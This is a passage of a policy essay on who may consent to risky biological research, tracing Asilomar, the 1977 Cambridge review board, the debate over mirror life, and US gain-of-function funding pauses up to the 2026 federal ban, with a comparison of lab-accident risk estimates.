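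Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy at Harvard, argued with Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Asilomar's organisers had also chosen which question to address. They treated recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety and left out weapons, ethics and the deliberate release of altered organisms, and people later fought over genetically modified crops without any settled way of discussing them. Berg defended this focus in later years, saying that safety was the urgent problem in 1975 and that altering human beings was still a distant prospect. In *Remembering the Future* (2015), Hurlbut added that Asilomar's admirers still take from it the lesson that scientists should say when a new technology is real enough for the public to discuss, while lawmakers wait to react. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple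 with "Mirror Life"*, report that participants in a Washington workshop still criticised Asilomar for excluding the public.

The main defence of Asilomar is that it worked. Its rules were cautious, and the feared epidemics never came. In the late 1970s Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested one of the original worries by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and most experiments soon needed no special approval. Half a century of work in thousands of laboratories is strong evidence that the ordinary experiments were safe.

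The safe outcome of the recombinant DNA experiments is not evidence that the biologists had the right to approve them. As with Hansson's engineer, whose weak bridge happened to hold, the decision has to be judged by what people knew when they made it. They knew very little in February 1975, which is a good argument for their caution, but someone other than the experimenters could still have judged whether that caution was enough.

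### How Cambridge said yes

In the spring of 1976, Harvard was planning to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest containment level, in an old biology building with a persistent ant infestation. Two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, had been feuding with Harvard for years and called a public hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. A speaker at the Washington workshop recalled that Vellucci told professors from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to explain themselves in plain English.

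Vellucci wanted a two-year ban. After a second hearing, in July, the city council asked for a three-month halt to work at P3 and P4. It later extended the halt, and the universities complied. The city manager then appointed eight residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA, to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, was a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. The others included a nurse, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a philosopher of science.

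The board met for about 100 hours over the following months. Members visited laboratories, questioned scientists from both sides, and held a mock trial in which advocates for and against the research cross-examined each other. By most accounts, they learned the biology they needed to follow the argument.

In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the work, on conditions stricter than the NIH's. Laboratories at P3 had to use disabled bacteria, check them for unexpected antibiotic resistance, and monitor whether any survived in the workers' guts. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member, and a new city committee would oversee them all. In February the council made these rules law for everybody in the city, including private companies, which the NIH guidelines did not cover.

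The board's members also explained why it had been necessary, writing that scientific knowledge could not justify introducing risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The workshop speaker quoted them as adding that such decisions should not be made "in the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

Cambridge came much closer to public consent than Asilomar had. The review board's members had no stake in the research, heard its strongest opponents, and could have said no. An elected council made the final decision. The main weakness was that the city manager chose only eight people to represent a city of about 100,000, and nobody asked the residents to vote.

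Gillum and colleagues write that industry challenged the rules and that the state's highest court upheld them. They may be thinking of a 1985 case that did not concern recombinant DNA, in which the court let Cambridge ban the consulting firm Arthur D. Little from testing nerve gas and other chemical weapons. They also write that the rules attracted Biogen because the company wanted clear and stable regulation. That is plausible, though being close to Harvard and MIT was another good reason for a biotechnology company to settle there. The rules at least didn't drive the industry away.

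### Could one city speak for everyone else?

The council had asked the board only about dangers to public health in Cambridge. If a dangerous microbe had escaped from Harvard, people in Boston, just across the river, would have been exposed to it within days and people in other countries within weeks. None of them had a vote in Cambridge or a seat on the board.

Like the Manduburra's agreement on the Great Barrier Reef, the city's approval could settle only its own people's complaint. Everyone else benefited from the extra safety rules but had not consented. The board's verdict still gave outsiders some reason to think the risk acceptable, because eight people with nothing to gain had heard both sides for months and then accepted the risk to their own families.

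A refusal would have applied only locally, and Harvard's biologists could have moved their bacteria to a town with weaker rules. Participants in the Washington workshop drew the same lesson for mirror life. They thought local bodies were better at involving the people nearby, but that without international coordination the research could move to wherever oversight was weakest.

### Why mirror bacteria might spread unchecked

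Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It could not evolve from existing life, because every molecule would have to reverse at once, so it would have to be made in a laboratory. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirmed in November that nobody has made one.

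*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) presents the main case for alarm. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by how well molecules fit together, and a mirror molecule fits poorly, like a left hand in a right-hand glove. Normally, certain immune cells cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces, which prompts other cells to make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted this cutting and have not reliably led to antibodies.

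Bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. If the body failed to clear a mirror bacterium, it could multiply in the tissues until it killed its host. The bacterium would need no special adaptation to humans, so it might infect many kinds of animals and plants.

The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria outdoors could not infect a mirror bacterium, many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not harm it. It would have more trouble finding food, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on those alone. Adamala and colleagues therefore could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would become an invasive species, spread through many ecosystems, and kill a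 large share of plants and animals, including people.

Several links in this argument are uncertain. The immune experiments used single molecules because no mirror bacteria exist. Bacteria are also coated in complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than its proteins would alone. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington predicted that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and said it "isn't going to survive well".

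Experiments could settle some of this without anyone building a mirror bacterium. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics are likely to work against mirror bacteria. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test next whether immune systems would detect the bacteria.

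### From a second tree of life to a warning

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave nearly four million dollars to two projects that aimed to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told The New York Times (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool", because a mirror cell would be a second tree of life. She later became first author of the warning against making mirror cells.

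Accounts differ on how concern about mirror life took hold. According to The New York Times, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt took his worries to Open Philanthropy, a large private funder. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, writes that someone at Open Philanthropy had suggested looking into it, and that in 2019 the organisation began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research, which included work on mirror life.

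Thirty-eight authors from ten countries published the warning in *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. They included specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease, as well as people who had hoped to make mirror bacteria. Most were sceptical at first, but they concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

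Safety features didn't reassure the scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium could be made to depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, as Curtiss did with ordinary bacteria when safer strains were demanded after Asilomar. But it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and anyone who obtained it could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Others could also copy the published method and leave the safeguard out. Mirror life research therefore can't use the compromise that restarted recombinant DNA research, which matched each experiment to a level of containment.

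In February 2025, at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal that "mirror life should not be created" unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. Scientists also met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. An official German committee on biological safety examined the warning and supported its main findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025).

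These discussions have included a wider range of participants than the first Asilomar, but the people who wrote the warning have organised much of the discussion. Eleven of them formed the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a small charity that supports debate on the subject. The fund requested the workshop behind the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) and helped pay for the one in Washington. It has invited critics, including Ellington, but a scientific group that raises an alarm and then supports the forums that discuss it still has some of the power over the question that Jasanoff and Hurlbut saw in the organisers of Asilomar.

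### What is ruled out, and what isn't

Smithsonian magazine quoted the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be a bad thing. There was less agreement about whether to prohibit the research at the Washington workshop in October 2025, which about 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and policy staff attended. Of those polled, 27 per cent would prohibit research explicitly aimed at mirror organisms, 31 per cent would not, and 42 per cent were unsure. None thought that making a mirror organism would be free of risk, and 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation.

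Gillum and colleagues nevertheless list as a point of consensus that efforts to create such organisms should not proceed. The two results are compatible if people think nobody should do the work but doubt that a ban is the right way to stop it. Even so, there is stronger agreement that the work is dangerous than about how to prevent it.

Hardly anybody wants to stop work on single mirror molecules. They cannot reproduce, and the body breaks them down slowly, which makes them promising as drugs. Several are in clinical trials. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. The UK government's *Mirror life* reports that experts at a British roundtable in January 2025 also wanted a clear line between individual components and anything that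 can replicate itself.

The dispute is about the intermediate steps, where the danger is almost entirely pathway risk. Cells make proteins with a molecular machine called a ribosome. A mirror ribosome would let laboratories produce mirror proteins quickly and cheaply, including possible drugs, but it might also be the most important missing part of a mirror cell. At the National Academies workshop, Ellington, who was sceptical about the organism's chances in the wild, still suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. He argued that scientists might get a mixture of purified mirror components to copy itself and then put it inside a membrane. Other participants thought large technical hurdles would remain even then. Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one as long as nobody ever put it into a cell.

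Adamala and colleagues set their limit at a later stage of research. They would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell, and would consider monitoring who buys mirror DNA components. They wanted most research on building ordinary cells from non-living parts to continue, although success there could provide a blueprint for a mirror cell. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that some experts worry most about progress in that field combining with progress on mirror molecules, without anyone in either field intending the result.

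### How far any of it binds

The warning and the entreaty bind only the people who signed them, and only as a matter of honour. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, an expert panel that advises the agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium but cannot order one. Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared one.

Funders have more leverage. In November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy published a statement headed "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms", and several other American funders have taken similar positions. Britain's public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The firmest rule so far is a US funding ban of July 2026 that covers mirror organisms. A company could still pay for the work itself without breaking any promise, and most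 countries probably have no law written specifically for mirror life.

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, would presumably cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon. But the treaty allows work with a peaceful purpose, and a drug company would say its work had one. Policy researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have listed an explicit ban on mirror cells under the treaty as one option.

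So far the voluntary halt seems to be holding. Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They were pleased with the response but said that scientific self-restraint was not enough. However, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, though this may refer to projects that have since ended.

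### Ting Zhu's objection

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to build a mirror ribosome since 2016. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) agreed that it should be uncontroversial to prohibit anything that could endanger human health or the environment, regardless of the handedness of its molecules. He objected to limiting basic research now to prevent something so distant.

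Zhu's best evidence is how slow the work is. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest anyone had reported. He was still years from a simplified mirror ribosome, which would make only short proteins. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of components, many of them not yet characterised, and all must be correctly folded and assembled. Nobody can yet build even an ordinary living cell from ready-made biological parts. He argued that if a danger this remote justified a moratorium, so would other speculative dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science.

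He proposed adaptive governance, which means tightening the rules as knowledge grows. The first ordinary cell assembled from biological parts and able to reproduce would serve as a checkpoint. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to act and would understand the danger better by then. In *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), John H. Evans and four colleagues also prefer staged decisions to a ban, with exploratory research reviewed at set points before it goes further.

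Kalra and colleagues reject adaptive governance, though without naming Zhu. They see few reliable warning signs along the way, and once a mirror organism exists it may be too late to prevent the harm. Zhu's checkpoint offers one warning sign if whoever reaches it says so, but scientists might create a mirror organism before reaching it. Adamala and colleagues describe a possible route in which scientists would gradually convert a living bacterium into a mirror bacterium, without ever assembling an ordinary cell from parts. Zhu replied that there was too little evidence that this would work. A safeguard that depends on his being right about that is weak when the possible loss is so large.

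Treaties also take years, and Cuéllar and colleagues think that a determined effort costing between $500 million and $1 billion, perhaps with help from artificial intelligence, could create mirror bacteria sooner than the usual estimate of ten years or more. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) repeats the technical report's less worrying view that creating them within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion.

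Zhu is more persuasive about the intermediate steps. He warned that banning the copying of genes long before anyone used it to make insulin would have been premature. His example is also evidence against him, because biologists did pause some of that work in 1974, and a team still produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978. But that pause lasted seven months, and a long halt on mirror ribosomes could deprive patients of useful drugs. Those patients could fairly complain if mirror bacteria turned out to be impossible or harmless.

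Zhu would lose more than most from a strict rule, and he declared competing interests. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would help others make mirror bacteria. They conclude that policymakers should also listen to people outside science. But Zhu's long experience in the lab also makes his account of the difficulties worth considering.

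### Agreement before anyone can gain

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 already had their technique and expected to use it again soon, whereas those who gave up mirror life had no working technique. Few people had staked a career on mirror life, no company was selling it, and no army relied on it. Drug developers can already make mirror molecules by ordinary chemistry, so they lose little by giving up the organism.

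Cuéllar and colleagues contrast this with nuclear weapons. When the great powers agreed in January 1946 to set up a UN commission on atomic energy, the United States had already used the bomb, and other countries did not want to give up the chance of having one. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not come into force until 1970, and it has only limited the spread.

Early agreement is also easier because nobody yet knows who would develop the technology first. A country that might get a valuable technology before others has a reason to resist a ban, and its rivals have a reason to suspect cheating. While every country is at least a decade away, each gives up about equally little by promising restraint. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are developing it, and to work with China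 before competition starts.

But a promise that is easy to keep today is weak evidence of what people will do when they could profit from breaking it. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company that promises to build "mirror life that is completely safe" and asks everyone to trust its containment. The company might produce studies to show that its bacterium could not survive outdoors. Under the entreaty, mirror life becomes acceptable once research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks, but the signatories did not say whom the research must convince. At Asilomar, the scientists who wanted to resume their experiments decided for themselves who had to be convinced.

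## Gain-of-function pauses and control through public funding

Whoever pays for research can stop work that the researchers want to continue. The American government did this to some experiments on influenza and coronaviruses in 2014, and in July 2026 it banned federal money for a much wider class of experiments, including the creation of mirror organisms. Because it also funds research in other countries, a funding decision in Washington can halt an experiment in Rotterdam, but not one that somebody else pays for.

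### Bird flu that spread between ferrets

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had devastated bird populations and killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from infected birds. It didn't spread from person to person, and virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. The American government funded the work of two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams altered the virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

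According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed somewhere in wild bird flu, but no single wild strain had them all. Supporters of the experiment thought wild bird flu might therefore be close to acquiring them all on its own, so health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for. Critics objected that the laboratory was making a virus that could cause a pandemic and existed nowhere else. They feared that it might escape or that someone might copy it from the published method. Nobody knows how dangerous the virus would be in people, though none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died.

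The American government asked an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish the results. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that the board first recommended leaving out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The board had no legal power over either journal, but the Dutch government legally required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent out his final paper.

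All these decisions were about publication. Both viruses already existed, and the United States had no general policy on whether anyone should make such a virus.

### The researchers' pause and the funder's pause

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. Other flu research continued. They still thought the work was safe and important, but planned a 60-day pause so that people could discuss it. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. As at Asilomar, the scientists who wanted to do the experiments decided when to resume them.

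In February 2013 the US health department set rules for funding such work. One required that natural evolution could produce the virus, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that would never arise outside a laboratory protects nobody, and such a virus can hurt people only by escaping the laboratory that made it. That August, 22 virologists announced that they wanted to do similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu (Klotz and Sylvester 2014, *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*). The department extended its rules to that strain the same month.

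The debate changed in 2014 after a series of accidents at American government laboratories. Staff shipped live anthrax they believed was dead, contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1, and found vials of smallpox virus that should have been gone for 35 years. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they showed that even the country's leading laboratories made basic mistakes. A group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks. A rival group including Fouchier and Kawaoka replied that the research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely.

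On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent in mammals or better at spreading through the air. The pause halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten continue. The head of an agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The government could only ask researchers with other funding to pause.

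During the pause the government consulted more widely than the organisers of Asilomar had. The National Academies held two international meetings, the private contractor Gryphon Scientific estimated the risks and benefits, and members of the public sent in comments. Officials in Washington still made the final decision. The health department lifted the pause on its own research in December 2017, when it adopted a new review process.

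### Four reviews in seven years

Under the 2017 framework, a departmental panel had to review any proposal likely to produce a pathogen that could spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Disease surveillance and vaccine production were exempt. The panel considered, among other things, whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The department could not fund a project that the panel rejected.

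In seven years the panel reviewed four projects. Two went ahead with changes, a third received money only for its less risky parts, and the panel rejected the fourth. Epstein doubts that these were the only relevant projects. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might produce the kind of pathogens the panel covers. They may have misunderstood the definition of these pathogens, but if they didn't, most of this research never reached the panel.

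The agency that funded a project also decided whether the review panel needed to see it. The NIH funded experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested the results in mice that carried a human receptor. The NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered this work, but it told the institute to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. According to the NIH, these viruses were too different genetically to have become the virus that causes Covid-19. Nobody has established where the pandemic began. Even if the laboratory had nothing to do with it, the NIH had a conflict of interest in deciding whether outsiders should review research it had already chosen to fund.

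In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020), Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted the government to publish each review in advance and work towards a common international approach. Neither happened under the 2017 framework.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House published a replacement policy that would have sent more kinds of research to review but, like its predecessors, covered only government-funded research. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Epstein's main criticism was that it dropped the No Blue Sky principle.

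The 2024 policy never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), it was due to start on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it on 5 May.

In the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and to end it in China and other "countries of concern". Agency heads could make exceptions if they reported them to the White House science office. That office had 120 days to write the new policy and 180 days to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal funding. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that with the order "the public can say 'no, don't take this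 risk'" (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*).

In July 2025 the NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Almost none of the 40 projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that the NIH staff in charge of virology had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. If he is right, funding officials can keep a government order from being applied to a field they oversee.

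### What the 2026 policy forbids

The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bears the date 20 July 2026 and came out eight days later, almost eleven months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for any research on a biological agent that meets two tests. First, the research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

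1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. weakening people's or animals' immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

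Second, the ban covers only research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The government defines these as substantial harm to a critical area such as public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include the loss of trade in an important farm product and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Such harm could stay within one country, so the ban covers much more than global downside risk. The government set no minimum probability for the consequences.

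In a footnote to the first outcome, the government added: "This includes creation of mirror organisms." Without the footnote, a laboratory could have argued that a mirror bacterium was a new organism rather than an enhanced version of an existing one. The footnote doesn't mention mirror molecules or mirror ribosomes. Research on single mirror molecules for use as drugs should be unaffected, but a project to build a mirror ribosome might need review if officials thought it could lead to an organism.

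Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes can still receive federal money after an independent review body has checked that it doesn't fall under the ban. Members may be government officials or outside experts, in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement. They must have no conflicts of interest, and their names will be public. Each year they may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless. But the funding agencies set up the body, and it only makes recommendations to them. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes the consultant Brenna Doran asking "who chooses who sits at the table".

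Each institution that proposes such research also needs its own panel of at least five specialists. The government only encourages institutions to include local community members on these panels. In 1977 Cambridge required every institution's safety committee to include a community member.

The government acknowledges in another footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law ("additional statutory action"). Universities that take federal money must report any privately funded research of this kind every year, but the government only urges them to stop it. A company with no federal money doesn't have to report, although failing to set up similar oversight may count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. Anyone who breaks the rules on federally funded work can lose current funding and be barred from more for up to five years. This is a serious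 threat to universities, but much less so to companies that have never applied for federal money.

The ban is formally in effect, but much of the system for implementing it may not exist yet. Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance, so both were due by the end of November 2026. As of early December, neither seems to have been announced publicly. Institutions have until January to form their own panels. Cobb (2026) explained in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that research suspended in 2025 would stay suspended until the guidance and the review process were in place, so the new policy has so far prolonged the pause on those 40 projects.

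### The government's case and the scientists' objections

Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, presented the policy as the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. He had said in 2025 that such research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might accidentally cause one. The policy goes further, ruling out some research "in any circumstance" because the benefits can't outweigh the risks. Bhattacharya also argued that funding agencies would no longer be judging their own projects. This is the strongest part of the government's case, because an agency's own judgment kept the Wuhan experiments from reaching the 2017 panel.

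The government's claim to have made the rules clearer is less convincing. ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness agency, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". But Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, called the line between banned and reviewable research ambiguous. Projects that pose a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome are banned, while those that "could potentially" have that outcome go to review, and the government never explains how large a risk counts as substantial. Adding to the confusion, officials are told in another footnote to weigh the medical benefits of some research against its dangers, though the ban is supposed to have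 settled that question.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill" on anything to do with infectious diseases. She also objected that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. Epstein had answered this objection to earlier rules by arguing that nobody should have to finish an experiment to learn whether it was safe to start. He is right, but under the new penalties a scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for years, so cautious scientists will avoid harmless work that comes close to the policy's definition.

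Allen Segal of ASM argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead. The suspensions also delay research on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Some of the other suspended projects didn't use pathogens, only the antibodies that people make against them.

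### One pandemic in 33 billion years

The benefit of a ban depends on how likely an accident is, and scientists' estimates of that likelihood have differed by a factor of millions. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethics paper that the NIH commissioned, compares the best-known estimates.

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby made theirs in 2014. They started from recorded infections in American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. In one laboratory working for one year, they put the chance that somebody would catch what they were studying at about 0.2 per cent. They then took the chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread around the world to be between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and the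 paper gives the expected toll as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (One of the lower figures seems to be a slip, since 0.01 per cent of 2 million is 200.)

Fouchier started from the same kind of data and calculated that his research would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. His estimate differs mainly because of how much he thought his precautions reduced the risk. His staff worked with the virus in sealed cabinets and were vaccinated against H5N1, and anyone exposed would have taken antiviral drugs and gone into isolation. If seven precautions each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, together they cut the risk by a factor of ten million.

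Failures in real laboratories are often connected. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't take the drugs or go into isolation. In the 2014 flu accident, the people who received the contaminated sample thought it contained a mild virus, so they had no reason to follow the rules for H5N1. Fouchier's figure assumes that failures are independent, which the record of accidents gives good reason to doubt.

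Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses. It applies an average infection rate to a laboratory that may be much safer than average, and its highest death toll assumes that the altered virus would kill about the same share of infected people as H5N1 had in known cases. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 11 infections in American laboratories between 2004 and 2010, and none of the infected workers died or passed the disease on. That is only mildly reassuring, because most of the microbes involved don't spread easily between people, and the gain-of-function experiments were meant to produce a virus that might.

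Gryphon Scientific's estimate, made for the government during the funding pause, was between the two. It put the chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the research happens in other countries. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. At the top of that range, a pandemic would be more likely than not within a century.

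### Giving permission when the experts disagree

A patient can consent to an operation without knowing the exact risk, but she would learn little from a surgeon who put her chance of death somewhere between one in a thousand and one in 33 billion. A government asked to approve the bird flu experiments was in a similar position.

Averaging the two estimates doesn't help, because the average depends almost entirely on the higher one. Nor can officials just choose the expert they trust more, because at such low probabilities the chance that the expert has made a mistake matters more than the number the expert gives. Suppose they are 99.9 per cent sure that Fouchier's calculation is right, and that if it is wrong, the true risk is the lowest one Lipsitch and Inglesby gave, one in ten thousand a year. That doubt alone adds one in ten million a year to the officials' estimate of the risk, over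 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

Officials can learn from the dispute which assumptions the safety of the work depends on. If Fouchier's estimate holds only for laboratories with vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets, then permission based on it should cover only those laboratories, and someone outside the laboratory should check that these precautions are in place. The government could also require laboratories to publish their accidents and near misses, which would narrow the disagreement over time. It matters who makes the estimates, since Fouchier was assessing his own laboratory and Lipsitch was already campaigning for restrictions.

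Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, proposed a test that relies less on exact numbers. They applied the Nuremberg Code's rule that an experiment's benefits must justify its danger and be unobtainable by safer methods. If a safer experiment would answer the same question, even a very small extra risk is hard to defend. They thought safer methods would do more for vaccines and surveillance. Supporters of the ferret experiments disagreed, but officials can judge which methods are more useful better than they can judge whether an accident will happen once in a thousand years or once in 33 billion.

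### What a funder can decide

A funder doesn't need much of a reason to refuse a grant, because nobody has a right to one, and American voters may decide through their government what their taxes pay for. In that sense Bhattacharya was right that the public could say no. But Congress never voted on this ban, and a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped the 2024 policy. A bill before Congress in 2025, the Risky Research Review Act, would have established a review board for federally funded research by law.

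Approving an experiment is different from refusing one, for the same reason that Cambridge could not accept a risk on Boston's behalf. The American government could authorize the spending on Fouchier's virus and perhaps accept the risk for its own citizens, but it could not accept the risk for the Dutch, or for people in poorer countries with fewer hospitals and less chance of getting a vaccine. In 2014 Klotz and Sylvester found no international rules for deciding whether such research should go ahead.

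A refusal to fund research doesn't bind laboratories with other backers. In 2013 a Chinese state laboratory in Harbin made hybrid bird flu viruses that spread through the air between guinea pigs. In Scientific American, Lipsitch described the United States as a major funder of this research but not the only one. The United States may also lose influence by withdrawing its funding. The NIH could tell the Wuhan institute to stop work if a virus grew too well, because the NIH was funding the work. Under the 2026 policy, American agencies can't fund research in China, so they can't attach conditions to it.

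Even inside the United States, it can be hard to tell which experiments federal money supports. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an older strain of the Covid-19 virus. The university said it hadn't needed NIH clearance because it had paid for the experiment itself, though NIH grants had helped develop the tools. Boston's public health commission and a university committee that included local residents had both approved the work. People living nearby therefore had more of a say than the federal framework would have given them.

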